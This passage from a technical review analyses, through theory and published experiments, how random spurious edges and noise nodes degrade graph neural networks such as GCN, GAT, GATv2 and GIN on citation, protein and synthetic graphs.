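The ratio of signal to scatter therefore falls by the same factor for a sum as for an average. The two differ in the scale of the numbers they pass to the next part of the network. At $f=0.5$ and $c=9$, the sum scatters about 3.2 times as widely as on the clean graph.

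Noise neighbours also shift the sum upwards when features are never negative, as with word counts. Suppose papers in one class have a feature of 0.8 and papers in the other 0.2, and every paper has four neighbours from its own class. The sums are 3.2 and 0.8, so a model trained on the clean graph would put its threshold at 2. Four noise neighbours with an average feature of 0.5 raise the sums to 5.2 and 2.8. The gap between the classes is as wide as before, but both sums are now above the threshold, so the model misclassifies every paper in the lower class. A model that used averages would still classify every paper correctly, because the averages move only from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.65 and 0.35, which are on either side of the original threshold of 0.5.

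A model trained on the noisy graph could move its threshold to 4. The calculation therefore predicts that noise harms summing models more than averaging models under evasion, but that much of this difference disappears under poisoning.

### Depth

Averaging over neighbours $L$ times gives a weighted average of the features at the ends of all $L$-step random walks from a node. At each step, a walk takes a genuine edge with a probability of about $1-f$, so it avoids spurious edges altogether with a probability of about

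$$(1-f)^L$$

At $p=0.5$, where a third of the neighbours are false, 44% of two-step walks and 20% of four-step walks use only genuine edges. The formula is approximate because walks tend to pass through nodes with many edges, where a smaller share of neighbours is false. A walk can also cross a spurious edge and come straight back.

Deeper models also average over more nodes, which reduces the scatter. As long as neighbourhoods keep expanding without much overlap, each layer multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio at $c=1$ by $\sqrt{1-f}$, relative to a clean graph at the same depth. At $f=0.5$, the ratio is half its clean-graph value after two layers and a quarter after four. Once the walks cover most of the graph, further layers weaken the signal without reducing the scatter much.

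Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath (2022), in *Effects of Graph Convolutions in Multi-layer Networks*, found the same pattern in networks with nonlinear layers. The exponent in their formula for the loss contains $|2h-1|$ after one averaging step and $(2h-1)^2$ after two. Random edges multiply $2h-1$ by $1-f$, so they multiply the two-step term by $(1-f)^2$. Two steps can still help in graphs that are not too sparse, because they can classify data whose class centres are closer together than one step can.

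Averaging can also destroy information when there are no spurious edges. In their data, each class consists of two clusters with opposite signs, so averaging the raw features within a class brings them close to zero. Averaging works only after an earlier layer has put both clusters of a class on the same side. The damage in a trained network therefore depends on what the model has learned before it averages, which the formula $(1-f)^L$ does not include.

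### How much information the graph still holds

A limit on what any model can do comes from measuring the information in the graph itself. *Statistical physics analysis of graph neural networks* (2025) uses a quantity $\lambda^2$ for this, which in the notation used here is

$$\lambda^2 = d(2h-1)^2$$

Spurious edges multiply $d$ by $1/(1-f)$ and $(2h-1)^2$ by $(1-f)^2$, so they multiply $\lambda^2$ by $1-f$, which is the square of the factor for one averaging step.

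Let $\varphi$ be the corresponding measure of information in the features. According to the threshold in *A Generalized Tikhonov Layer for Interpretable-by-design Graph Neural Networks* (2026), recovering the classes better than chance without any labels requires

$$\lambda^2+\varphi>1$$

In the Cora-like example, $\lambda^2$ falls from about 1.5 on the clean graph to about 0.77 at $f=0.5$. The graph alone is then no longer enough, but features with $\varphi$ above 0.23 make up the difference, even if they would not be enough alone. A noisy graph can therefore still be worth using if the model combines it well with the features.

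Because the limit concerns the data, it applies to trained, deep and attention-based models. It is exact only for very large graphs with no labels. If a fixed share of the labels is known, labelled neighbours provide some evidence even below the threshold.

### When attention should help

*Graph Attention is Not Always Beneficial* compares attention with plain averaging in the same kind of random graph. It defines structure noise as $1/(2h-1)$ and feature noise as $s/\mu$. Attention improves the signal-to-noise ratio when structure noise exceeds feature noise, and can lower it when feature noise is larger.

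Random edges raise structure noise to $1/[(1-f)(2h-1)]$. In the Cora-like example, attention should help on the clean graph if $\mu/s$ is above 0.62, and this threshold drops to 0.31 at $f=0.5$. The theory therefore predicts that attention becomes more useful as spurious edges are added, provided the features stay clean.

The attention rule in this analysis gives a neighbour a high weight if its feature has the same sign as the node's own and a low weight otherwise. This filters out many neighbours from the other class. But if $\mu=s$, the node's own feature has the wrong sign 16% of the time, and attention then favours the neighbours that share the error. The rule also gives little protection against noise nodes, because half of them have the matching sign by chance and get the high weight however extreme their features are.

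The result shows what attention could achieve with this rule, which was set by hand for features that are single numbers. A trained GAT has to learn its own rule, so it may not find this one and may fall well short of the result. The rule ranks neighbours in opposite orders for the two classes, and Brody and colleagues proved that a single attention unit in the original GAT cannot do this.

### How a random graph can drown good features

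*Node Feature Kernels Increase Graph Convolutional Network Robustness* (Seddik, Lutzeyer and colleagues, 2022) proves that a GCN can fail to fall back on each node's own features when all the edges are random. The paper studies a one-layer "random GCN", whose weights are random instead of learned, in the limit where the numbers of nodes, features and hidden units all grow together.

In this limit, the main pattern in the model's output is the leading eigenvector of a matrix of similarities between the nodes' outputs. This eigenvector can align with the labels if the graph contains class structure, but the alignment falls to zero if the graph is completely random, however informative the features are.

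The complete loss occurs because the graph is dense. Each node's number of neighbours grows in proportion to the number of nodes, so its own feature's share of the total shrinks toward zero. A Cora paper with four neighbours would keep about a fifth of its own feature in one GCN layer, so it should not suffer the same complete loss.

Their remedy adds a node feature kernel, a matrix of similarities between the nodes' feature vectors, to the adjacency matrix. The practical version computes similarities only along existing edges and gives the graph and the kernel equal weight. Seddik and colleagues tested it with trained GCNs on synthetic graphs of 1,600 nodes:

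| Graph | Change to edges | GCN | GCN with kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| No class structure | None | 50.5% | 66.4% |
| Homophilous | None | 64.4% | 62.3% |
| Homophilous | 50% added | 60.5% | 68.2% |
| Homophilous | 100% added | 53.7% | 66.6% |
| Homophilous | 50% removed, 50% added | 50.5% | 63.4% |

With two classes, guessing gives about 50% accuracy. As predicted, the GCN does no better than guessing on the graph without class structure, while the kernel recovers some of the information in the features.

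The "homophilous" graph is a severe test because its homophily is only about 0.52. Same-class pairs have a 27.5% chance of an edge and different-class pairs 25%, so each node has about 420 neighbours. The added edges can join only unconnected pairs, which in such a dense graph are slightly more likely to be of different classes. Adjusted for this and starting from the clean accuracy of 64.4%, the averaging formula predicts an accuracy of about 60% after adding 50% more edges and 57% after adding 100%. The first prediction is close to the measured 60.5%, but the second is about three points too high, perhaps because the noise also makes it harder to learn good weights.

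Much of the kernel's benefit probably comes from restoring each node's own feature vector. In these data, the product of a node's vector with itself is about 1, while its product with another node's vector is typically about 0.02 in size, so the kernel gives far more weight to the node itself than to any neighbour. GraphSAGE's separate copy of the node's vector might have a similar effect.

Contrary to the theory, accuracy with the kernel on the homophilous graph rises from 62.3% to 71.6% when 20% of the edges are removed, so differences of a few points in these tests deserve caution. The proof covers only one layer with random weights and no attention. In the tests, a sufficiently wide random GCN matched a trained one, and the kernel also helped trained four-layer models when edges were added, but the proof doesn't guarantee either result.

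### When averaging removes noise

Averaging can also protect a model if the edges are genuine and the noise is in the features. Liu, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *How Powerful is Implicit Denoising in Graph Neural Networks*, call this implicit denoising. They compare a model trained on noisy features with the best possible model for clean features on the same graph. After $k$ training steps of size $\alpha$, their bound on the difference in clean-data loss is

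$$O\left(\frac{1}{2k\alpha}\right)+O\left(\frac{\tau\log n}{n}\right)$$

The first term shrinks with training. In the second, $\tau$ measures how unevenly the model spreads its weight over the nodes it averages. If it spreads the weight equally over $q$ nodes, $\tau/n$ is $1/q$, so the noise falls as the average includes more nodes. On a complete graph, where every node is joined to every other, $\tau$ reaches its minimum of 1. Since $\tau$ is set by the node whose average has the most concentrated weight, a single isolated node raises it to $n$ and makes the bound useless.

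The theorem assumes independent feature noise with mean zero, a linear model, bounded weights and a smooth squared-error loss. The printed lemma behind it also has a problem. It bounds the noise summed over all nodes, but on a complete graph every node receives the same small average error, and the sum does not vanish as the graph grows. The argument does work for the noise at each node, which is what matters for classification.

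Liu and colleagues trained models on features with added Gaussian noise. On ogbn-products, a large, well-connected graph of products, raising the noise level from 0.1 to 1 lowered an MLP's accuracy from 59.7% to 38.1%, but a GCN's only from 75.6% to 72.8%.

The benefit was much smaller on a sparse graph with a different kind of noise. With each binary word feature in Cora flipped with a probability of 10%, a GCN reached 22.9%, barely above the MLP's 21.2%, while the paper's own model, which averages over many more steps, reached 77.5%. Because most entries in Cora are zero, flipping mainly adds false words, so this noise does not have the zero mean that the theorem assumes.

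The theorem takes the graph as given, so these results reveal little about the effect of spurious edges. Random edges can even lower $\tau$ by spreading each average over more nodes. A complete graph removes feature noise best, but it gives every node the same average, which makes the classes indistinguishable. The bound can still be small in this case because it compares against a clean-feature model that can't distinguish the classes either. The theorem also doesn't cover noise nodes, because they dilute the signal as well as adding scatter.

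### Bounds on how far the output can move

Another line of theory limits how much a GNN's output can change when the graph changes, whatever the labels are. Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro (2019), in *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks*, analyse networks built from graph filters. If $S$ is a matrix that represents the graph and $x$ holds one number per node, a filter computes

$$h_0x+h_1Sx+h_2S^2x+\dots$$

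with learned coefficients $h_k$. Each further power of $S$ brings in information from one step further away. A GCN layer uses only the $S$ term, before its nonlinear function.

The filter's effect depends on the eigenvalues of $S$, and changing the graph moves them. Gama and colleagues therefore require that the filter's response change at most $C$ times as fast as the eigenvalue. For a network with $L$ layers and $F$ features in each hidden layer, the change in output for an input of length 1 is then at most

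$$C(1+\delta\sqrt n)\,L F^{L-1}\varepsilon$$

plus terms of order $\varepsilon^2$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the size of the change in $S$, after the best possible relabelling of the nodes, and $\delta$ measures how far the eigenvectors of that change differ from those of the graph. It is never more than 8.

The bound is very loose for added edges. Take a two-layer network on a graph of Cora's size, with $C=1$ and the worst-case $\delta$. The filters cannot amplify their input, so two outputs cannot differ by more than $2F$. The bound is tighter than $2F$ only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0024. Adding one spurious edge between two nodes with four neighbours each puts a new entry of about 0.17 into the normalised adjacency matrix, which, ignoring relabelling, is about 70 times that threshold.

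Measured changes in output are much smaller than the bounds allow. In Brown's tests on Cora, the change in output divided by the change in the matrix averaged about 2.5 to 3 for most kinds of perturbation. It also grew roughly in proportion to the number of random edges, consistent with the bound. Gama and colleagues likewise found their bound loose in a film-recommendation test, although training the filters to respond more gradually made the output more stable.

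They also prove a version without the factor $\sqrt n$, but it covers only stretching or shrinking existing edge weights. The factor remains for more general changes measured relative to the graph's own edge weights, and the later restatement in *Graph Neural Networks* (2020) also includes it.

The bound requires both graphs to have the same nodes, so it applies to noise nodes only if they are already in the original graph as isolated nodes. Ordinary training does not guarantee a small $C$. The bound does not cover attention, because attention weights depend on the features and so do not form a fixed filter. Like Brown's score, the bound does not show whether a change makes a prediction wrong; showing that requires a certificate for the prediction itself.

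### When the correct answer changes

New edges can be real evidence, so a model should sometimes change its predictions. Gosch and colleagues use the contextual stochastic block model to determine when. Since they know how the graph was generated, they can compute each node's most likely class from all the available evidence. They call a model over-robust if it first predicts the correct class and keeps that prediction after the evidence favours the other class.

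With their edge probabilities, a same-class edge is 4.2 times as likely as a different-class edge. An average node has about three edges to its own class and fewer than one to the other, so three new edges to the other class can be enough to reverse the evidence. When the class centres were one standard deviation apart, adding different-class edges changed the most likely class for these shares of test nodes:

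| Added edges | Nodes whose most likely class changes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% |
| 2 | 25.7% |
| 3 | 46.8% |
| 4 | 66.6% |
| The node's degree plus 2 | 99.4% |

When an attack can change as many edges as a node has, the altered graph often no longer supports the node's original label. A model that still predicts that label is credited with robustness it should not have, which is called over-robustness. Gosch and colleagues allowed this many changes per node and connected nodes to the different-class nodes with the most similar features. When the features were weak, with class centres half a standard deviation apart, 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness was over-robustness. Adding label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the edges, reduced this to 20.9% without lowering accuracy.

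All the GNNs they tested were over-robust, including GAT and GATv2, so this finding, unlike the filter bounds, applies to trained attention models. An MLP, which ignores edges, was the most over-robust. They also proved that the best possible classifier for a newly added node can be both accurate and robust in their sense, so accuracy doesn't require over-robustness. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a classifier.

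Random edges reverse the evidence much less often than these deliberate ones, because about half of them lead to the node's own class. If a node has neutral features and three more same-class than different-class edges, four deliberately chosen edges always reverse the evidence. Four random edges have only a 1 in 16 chance of doing so, because all four must lead to the other class.

Whether the model should keep its original answer also depends on what the new edges represent. Real citations are evidence about the paper, so the model should respond to them, but edges that a tester added as noise don't change the paper's true subject, so keeping the answer is right. A model given only the graph may be unable to distinguish these cases.

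On real data, nobody knows the exact probabilities needed to compute the most likely class, so over-robustness is hard to measure directly. Gosch and colleagues found that, on a version of Cora, the median node among those with a single edge needed more than 10 edge changes before a GCN's prediction for it changed. They suspect that the most resistant predictions are over-robust, but could not confirm this without a reference classifier.

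## Experiments with random spurious edges

Training a model on a graph with added random edges may halve its accuracy or barely change it. Most of the difference seems to come from what information the model receives about a node apart from its edges. Fox and Rajamanickam's experiments are at one extreme, because their nodes have only structural information.

### A graph with only structure to learn from

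Fox and Rajamanickam's ring of houses has 2,664 nodes and 3,996 edges, so each node has three neighbours on average. The six classes are structural positions, such as the peak of a house's roof. They add spurious edges, keep the original labels, and then train a three-layer GIN on 20 labelled nodes per class. They score it by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and then averages across classes.

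On the clean graph, the GIN is almost perfect even with one labelled node per class. At an edge-noise ratio of $p=0.25$, where the contamination fraction $f$ is 20%, its average F1 is below 50%. That is still better than the roughly 17% expected from guessing among six classes, but the model has lost most of its advantage over guessing. The curve flattens from about $p=0.3$.

The decline is much the same whether the false edges can join any two nodes or only nodes within two or three steps of each other. Above $p=0.25$ the three curves separate, and scores are lowest for the three-step version. Nearby nodes in the ring of houses often have different roles, so keeping the noise local doesn't help here, though it probably would in a citation graph.

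At $p=0.15$, adding labels raises the median F1 until it levels off at 70–72%, which takes 64 to 128 labelled nodes per class, or 14% to 28% of the whole graph.

Extra graphs help more. Fox and Rajamanickam generated a second noisy ring by the same rule and trained the GIN on all 2,664 of its labels as well as the original 120. In a variant, they replaced the second ring with ten small noisy rings of 264 nodes each. These are the relative gains in median F1, with the full-size ring first and the small rings second:

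| $p$ | False edges within two steps | Within three steps | Anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.6% / 2.5% | 7.0% / 5.6% | 7.4% / 4.8% |
| 0.15 | 18.1% / 11.4% | 16.9% / 8.9% | 22.7% / 19.9% |
| 0.30 | 58.7% / 37.6% | 26.4% / 18.5% | 25.8% / 20.3% |

By $p=0.3$ the scores without the extra graphs are below about 50%, so even the largest gain leaves F1 under 80%. The ten small rings help less than the full-size one, possibly because each training epoch uses only one small ring, although together they have almost as many labels. Both versions need a clean graph of the same kind, its labels and the rule that generates the noise. Few users would have all of these, and the paper suggests treating the gains as an upper bound.

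This is an unusually hard case because false edges corrupt both the neighbourhoods and the degree features, which are all the evidence the model has. At $p=0.25$, with false edges placed anywhere in the graph, a node gains 0.75 false neighbours on average, and about 47% of nodes keep their true degree. For a node with three neighbours, the chance that it and all three neighbours keep their true degrees is about 5%, and a three-layer model also uses information from nodes up to three edges away.

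The labels also describe nodes' positions before the noise was added. If the peak of a roof gains an edge to a distant part of the ring, it no longer has the structure that defines its class, and another node may now have a similar structure. Part of the drop in F1 is therefore probably due to lost information that no model could recover. GIN may also contribute to the drop, since its sums respond to every extra neighbour, but Fox and Rajamanickam tested no other model for comparison.

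### Static and dynamic attention

If nodes have informative features, a model can in principle recognise a false edge because its two ends don't match. Whether an attention model can use the mismatch depends on how it scores neighbours. In the original GAT, the score that a receiving node $v$ gives to a neighbour $u$ is

$$e_{vu}=\text{LeakyReLU}\left(a_1^\top W h_v + a_2^\top W h_u\right)$$

where $a_1$, $a_2$ and $W$ are learned, and LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. The receiver contributes only the first term, which is the same for all its neighbours. LeakyReLU and the exponential weighting that follows both preserve order, which is why each GAT unit has the single fixed ranking mentioned earlier. Brody and colleagues call this static attention. The receiver can only make the weights more or less even.

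Attention is dynamic if, for any choice of a preferred node for each receiver, some setting of the learned weights gives every receiver's preferred node the highest score. Brody and colleagues prove that GATv2 meets this definition. It applies the vector $a$ after the nonlinear function instead of before it:

$$e_{vu}=a^\top\,\text{LeakyReLU}\left(W[h_v\,\|\,h_u]\right)$$

Suppose neural-network papers have the single feature $1$ and genetics papers have $-1$. GATv2 can learn the score

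$$e_{vu}=\text{LeakyReLU}(h_v+h_u)+\text{LeakyReLU}(-h_v-h_u)$$

If LeakyReLU multiplies negative numbers by 0.2, this comes to $2-0.4=1.6$ for two papers of the same kind and 0 for two of different kinds. After the exponential weighting, a matching neighbour counts about five times as much as a mismatched one, for either kind of receiving paper.

GAT usually runs several attention units, or heads, each with its own fixed order, which partly makes up for the limitation. Brody and colleagues measured this effect on an artificial task where each node has to pick out the one neighbour that shares its attribute. With one head, GAT could not fit even the training data. With eight heads, it fitted the training data but did poorly on new graphs. GATv2 with one head solved the task perfectly when each node had 100 neighbours.

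They tested robustness to noise by adding random edges to ogbn-arxiv and to ogbn-mag, a larger academic network where the task is to predict a paper's venue. They retrained the models at each noise level up to $p=0.5$ and averaged ten runs. On the clean graphs, GATv2 led GAT by 0.3 points on ogbn-arxiv and 0.4 on ogbn-mag. Accuracy fell for both models as noise increased, but more slowly for GATv2. The accuracies on ogbn-arxiv stayed between roughly 66% and 72%, so even GAT lost only a few points when a third of the neighbours were spurious.

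Brody and colleagues suggest that dynamic attention learns to give false edges low weights. They found some support for this in a third model, which uses the dot-product attention of Transformers. This model can also change its ranking of neighbors from one receiving node to the next, though under somewhat narrower conditions than GATv2, and it was more robust to the noise than GAT. Comparing the weights on false and genuine edges would test the explanation more directly.

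### Noise in the features instead of the edges

In *Learnable Graph Convolutional Attention Networks*, Javaloy, Sánchez-Martín and colleagues (2022) ran the same kind of edge test on ogbn-arxiv, adding spurious edges up to $p=0.5$. In a separate experiment, they left the edges unchanged and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 1 to the features. GAT and GATv2 handled spurious edges better than a GCN but were quite sensitive to feature noise, which the GCN handled better.

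An attention score compares two feature vectors, so noise in either vector can produce a bad weight. A plain average over a paper and 14 neighbours shrinks independent feature noise to about a quarter of its size, but it gives false neighbours the same weight as real ones. The result agrees with the theoretical prediction that attention helps when structure noise is larger than feature noise.

Javaloy and colleagues then combined the two approaches in a model that can average features before it scores them. It replaces each vector in the attention score with

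$$\tilde h_v=\frac{h_v+\lambda_2\sum_{u\in N(v)}h_u}{1+\lambda_2|N(v)|}$$

and multiplies the whole score by $\lambda_1$. Each layer learns its own $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, both between 0 and 1. When $\lambda_1=0$, all neighbours get equal weight and the layer is a plain average. When $\lambda_1=1$ and $\lambda_2=0$, it is ordinary attention, and when both are 1, it compares neighbourhood averages instead of single nodes. The combined model was the most robust of those tested to both kinds of noise. In all five runs on the clean ogbn-arxiv graph, a version based on GATv2 learned to use attention over averaged features in the first layer, nearly uniform weights in the second and a plain average in the third.

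Experiments with synthetic graphs show that averaging before scoring is risky if many edges are false. The features form three groups, centred at $-\mu$, 0 and $\mu$, and the model has to separate the middle group from the other two. Two nodes in the same group have a 50% chance of sharing an edge. For two nodes in different groups, the chance is raised from 0 to 50%, where the edges contain no information about the groups.

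With the group centres one standard deviation apart, ordinary attention failed at every level of edges between groups, while attention over averages was perfect as long as few edges crossed. With the centres about 43 standard deviations apart, ordinary attention was perfect at every level, and attention over averages got worse as more edges crossed. Ordinary attention's perfect score is weak evidence of robustness to edges, because a small neural network could presumably use the features alone to separate groups that far apart.

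### Citation networks with up to as many false edges as real ones

Goel and Kanniainen report the most recent curves for plain models, varying $p$ from 0.1 to 0.9 on four citation networks with 20 training labels per class. On Cora, a GCN's accuracy falls from 79.9% on the clean graph to 72.6% at $p=0.5$ and 67.9% at $p=0.9$. On Citeseer, it falls to 56.5% at $p=0.9$.

Plotted against $p$, the Cora curve flattens slightly, with accuracy falling by about 15 points per unit of $p$ in the first stretch and 12 in the second. Plotted against $f$, it appears to steepen, since accuracy falls by 7.3 points over the first 33 percentage points of contamination and by 4.7 over the next 14. With five seeds the change in slope is only suggestive, but there is no sign that the GCN becomes less sensitive as noise increases, which the usual plot against $p$ might suggest.

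GAT did no better than the GCN on Cora. Its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 66.6% at $p=0.9$ and varied more across seeds, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points against 1.1 for the GCN. Attention's advantage on ogbn-arxiv therefore does not hold for every dataset. Cora's 140 labelled papers may be too few for a model to learn which neighbours to weight more heavily. Brody and colleagues make a similar point about Pubmed, whose 60 training nodes limit what a more flexible attention model can learn.

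Deleting half of Cora's edges left the GCN at 72.7%, almost exactly where adding the same number left it. The earlier tests in which additions did more harm than removals included much smaller changes. Cora papers have only about four edges on average, and a paper with two edges has roughly a 1 in 4 chance of losing both when half the edges are deleted. At that level, losing genuine evidence may do as much harm as adding false evidence.

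Two older papers continue to $p=1$, where half of the neighbours are false on average. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Feature Gating Networks*, let a model decide separately for each feature how far to rely on the neighbours:

$$h_v'=\sigma\left((1-s)\odot Wh_v+\sum_{u\in N(v)}s\odot\frac{Wh_u}{\sqrt{d_v d_u}}\right)$$

Here $s$ is a list of learned weights, one per feature, $d$ is a node's degree, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Where a weight is close to zero, the node keeps its own value for that feature and does not use its neighbours' values. The three versions of the model learn one list for the whole graph, one for each node, or one for each pair of linked nodes.

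At $p=1$ this model beat a GCN by 3.5 points on Cora, 4.8 on Citeseer and 8.1 on Pubmed. In the paper's main comparison on clean graphs, the two models were within half a point on Cora and Citeseer and about 1.2 points apart on Pubmed, so nearly all of the lead appeared as the noise increased.

In *Curriculum Learning for Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2023) add edges to training gradually until all are included, starting with those easiest to predict from the model's current node vectors. An edge's weight depends partly on the share of training steps that have included it, so a false edge that enters late has less influence.

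At $p=1$, the method beat its closest competitor on Cora by 4.4% when built on a GCN and by 2.8% when built on a GIN. On Citeseer, the margins were 6.1% and 3.5%. These appear to be relative improvements, not percentage points. Zhang and colleagues call the added edges an adversarial attack, but they choose the edges at random, so the experiment doesn't show what a deliberate attacker could do.

### A protein network with almost no node features

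Fu and colleagues tested five models on ogbn-proteins, a network of 132,534 proteins with an average of 597 neighbours. The table gives the relative loss of ROC-AUC under three kinds of random change. Graphormer and SGFormer are graph transformers, which let a node attend to others beyond its immediate neighbours. AdvSynGNN is their own method.

| Model | 5% added | 5% added and 5% removed | 10% removed |
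|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 4.8% | 8.0% | 6.7% |
| GraphGAN | 7.2% | 11.0% | 9.8% |
| Graphormer | 4.0% | 6.4% | 5.6% |
| SGFormer | 2.9% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| AdvSynGNN | 1.1% | 2.1% | 1.9% |

The GCN's loss is large for a contamination fraction below 5%. If its clean ROC-AUC is about 72.5%, as in the comparison by Brody and colleagues, a 4.8% relative loss is about 3.5 points, or around 16% of its advantage over random guessing, which scores 50%. The averaging formula predicts that this much noise would lower the signal-to-noise ratio by only about 2%.

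A likely reason is that the proteins, as Javaloy and colleagues note, have no features of their own. The dataset's features describe the edges, and Fu and colleagues build a protein's features by averaging over its edges. False edges can then corrupt a node's features as well as its neighbourhood, much as they do in the ring of houses. The extent of the corruption would depend on the feature values the tester assigns to the false edges.

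Small differences between models on this network should also be interpreted cautiously. When Javaloy and colleagues changed only how they drew a GCN's random starting weights, its ROC-AUC rose from 61.1% to 80.1%, an increase more than five times the estimated effect of the added edges.

### Why some curves are steep and others flat

The contamination fraction alone clearly doesn't determine the damage:

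| Graph | Model | $f$ | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of houses | GIN | 20% | F1 falls from nearly 100% to below 50% |
| ogbn-proteins | GCN | 5% | ROC-AUC falls by about 3.5 points |
| Cora | GCN | 33% | Accuracy falls from 79.9% to 72.6% |
| ogbn-arxiv | GAT | 33% | Accuracy falls from 71.5% to no lower than about 66% |

Feature quality probably explains the most. Javaloy and colleagues trained an edge-blind baseline on several clean datasets, using 70% of the nodes for training. Its accuracy indicates how much a model could lose if it learned to disregard a corrupted graph completely:

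| Dataset | Edges ignored | GCN | Gain from edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook pages | 75.9% | 94.8% | 18.9 points |
| Cora | 72.8% | 86.7% | 13.9 points |
| DBLP (citations) | 75.5% | 84.2% | 8.7 points |
| Citeseer | 73.0% | 75.8% | 2.7 points |
| Pubmed | 88.1% | 88.5% | 0.4 points |
| Coauthor CS (researchers) | 94.9% | 93.9% | −1.0 points |

With this many labels, a model that could ignore spurious edges would lose at most about 0.4 points on Pubmed, however many were added. A GCN can't ignore them, because it mixes in every neighbour with a fixed weight. That may be why the feature-gating model of Jin and colleagues had its largest lead over a GCN on Pubmed.

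The gain from edges should be larger when labels are scarce. In the tests of Goel and Kanniainen, a GCN with 140 labels reached 72.6% on Cora at $p=0.5$. The edge-blind model needed about 1,900 labels to match that, although on a different split of the data. Even with a third of the neighbours false, the edges still helped considerably. In the simplest theoretical example, the break-even point was at about this noise level, but that example compared a node's own feature with a single average over its neighbours. A two-layer GCN uses both and also draws on neighbours of neighbours.

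Homophily matters too, and its effect is not a straight line. Zhang and colleagues generated graphs with ten equal classes and measured accuracy at different levels of homophily:

| Homophily | GCN | GIN | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| 0.7 | 97.5% | 97.8% | 95.3% |
| 0.5 | 87.2% | 85.3% | 85.9% |
| 0.3 | 65.2% | 64.1% | 71.1% |
| 0.2 | 56.5% | 53.6% | 67.3% |
| 0.1 | 50.8% | 48.3% | 62.6% |

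With ten equal classes, one random edge in ten joins nodes of the same class, so spurious edges change homophily from $h$ to $(1-f)h+f/10$. At $p=1$ this takes a graph from 0.9 to 0.5, from 0.5 to 0.3 or from 0.3 to 0.2. The GCN column gives losses of about 13, 22 and 9 points for these changes. The same amount of noise is most harmful in the middle of the range because a very homophilous graph can lose more homophily before the GCN misclassifies its nodes, and a graph with low homophily has less useful structure for the noise to destroy.

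These are rough estimates. A graph with added edges keeps all its genuine edges, so the noise should be milder than the table implies. But different-class edges in these synthetic graphs mostly join similar classes, so they are more informative than random edges would be.

GraphSAGE loses much less than the other two models at low homophily. At 0.1 it is about 12 points ahead of the GCN, though slightly behind at 0.9. This fits the prediction that keeping a node's own vector separate lets a model still use it when the node's neighbors are unhelpful.

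The model of Jin and colleagues can also regulate its reliance on neighbours. Its learned weights on the neighbours went as low as 0.06 for some features on BlogCatalog, a social network with low homophily, but never fell below 0.55 on Cora. On the clean BlogCatalog graph, it reached about 96% accuracy, against 79% for the GCN. So on a graph with low homophily, a model that can regulate this reliance may be much more accurate than a GCN before any noise is added.

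A high average degree can't by itself explain the fairly flat curves on ogbn-arxiv, and better features or more training labels may matter more. Nodes with many genuine neighbours have more evidence to offset false ones, but uniform noise gives every node the same expected number of false neighbours, whatever its own degree. At $p=0.5$ that is about two on Cora and seven on ogbn-arxiv. For a paper with two genuine neighbours, about half of all neighbours would then be false on Cora and more than three quarters on ogbn-arxiv. Brody and colleagues suspect that dynamic attention is most useful where nodes have many neighbours, but they left this for later work.

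The curves may also be flatter because Fox and Rajamanickam, Brody and colleagues, Goel and Kanniainen, and Zhang and colleagues all train on the noisy graph, which lets their models adapt to the noise. According to the earlier calculation, models that sum over neighbours, such as GIN, should be affected most when the noise is added only at test time. Comparing the same noise added before training and only at test time would be an easy way to check this.

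### Curves from papers with a method to promote

Except for the ring of houses, all of these curves come from papers that introduce a new model or training method, and the new method does well in each. The researchers who propose a method also choose the datasets, the noise levels and how much to tune the competing models. The test can also resemble the new method's training. AdvSynGNN, for example, trains on graphs whose edges have been altered by a generator, so random edge changes at test time are similar to those in its training, while the plain GCN is trained without such changes.

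The standard model's drop in accuracy is probably more trustworthy than the new model's ranking, because the new model's inventors have less at stake in the exact size of that drop. Poor tuning could still exaggerate it, and absolute accuracies aren't comparable between papers. A plain GCN on clean Cora scores 79.9% in Goel and Kanniainen's tests, 85.7% in Zhang and colleagues' tests and 87.0% in Jin and colleagues' tests, partly because they split the data differently.

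Results deserve more weight when they don't favour the researchers' own method. Javaloy and colleagues had no stake in whether GAT or a GCN is more robust to false edges, and they found that GAT is more robust on ogbn-arxiv. Goel and Kanniainen report that on Cora at $p=0.9$, a GCN reaches 72.3% with their own graph repair and 74.8% with a competing learned repair.

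## Experiments with random noise nodes

Most measurements of the effect of random noise nodes come from papers about deliberate attacks, which use random nodes as a baseline for comparison with a new attack. Researchers proposing an attack have little reason to make that baseline strong, so the published figures may understate the harm. The figures also combine the effects of several changes, because each noise node adds features, edges and sometimes a label. A few other experiments change only one of these, on existing nodes.

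### Random features, edges and labels together

Sun and colleagues ran the test closest to pure noise. They gave each noise node a random label, random edges at about the original graph's density, and features equal to the dataset's average plus Gaussian noise. They then trained a GCN and averaged its accuracy over five data splits. A second baseline, preferential attachment, differs only in that noise nodes are more likely to link to nodes that already have many neighbours.

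The table gives accuracy with random edges first and preferential edges second. Cora-ML is a dataset related to Cora, with 2,810 papers and a higher average degree of about 5.7.

| Noise nodes added | Share of training examples that are noise | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | 77.3% | 85.6% |
| 1% | 9% | 84.0% / 82.7% | 75.8% / 75.8% | 84.9% / 84.9% |
| 2% | 17% | 83.6% / 83.8% | 75.3% / 72.3% | 83.9% / 84.5% |
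| 5% | 33% | 82.0% / 80.4% | 74.5% / 71.6% | 81.5% / 81.3% |
| 10% | 50% | 75.6% / 77.4% | 71.5% / 68.1% | 77.0% / 76.2% |

With 10% noise nodes and random edges, the GCN loses 9.7 points on Cora-ML, 5.8 on Citeseer and 8.5 on Pubmed, although the contamination fraction $f$ is only about 9%. In Goel and Kanniainen's edge-noise tests, a GCN on Cora lost only 7.3 points when a third of all neighbours were false. Each false neighbour therefore seems to do far more harm when it is a noise node than when it is a misplaced real paper.

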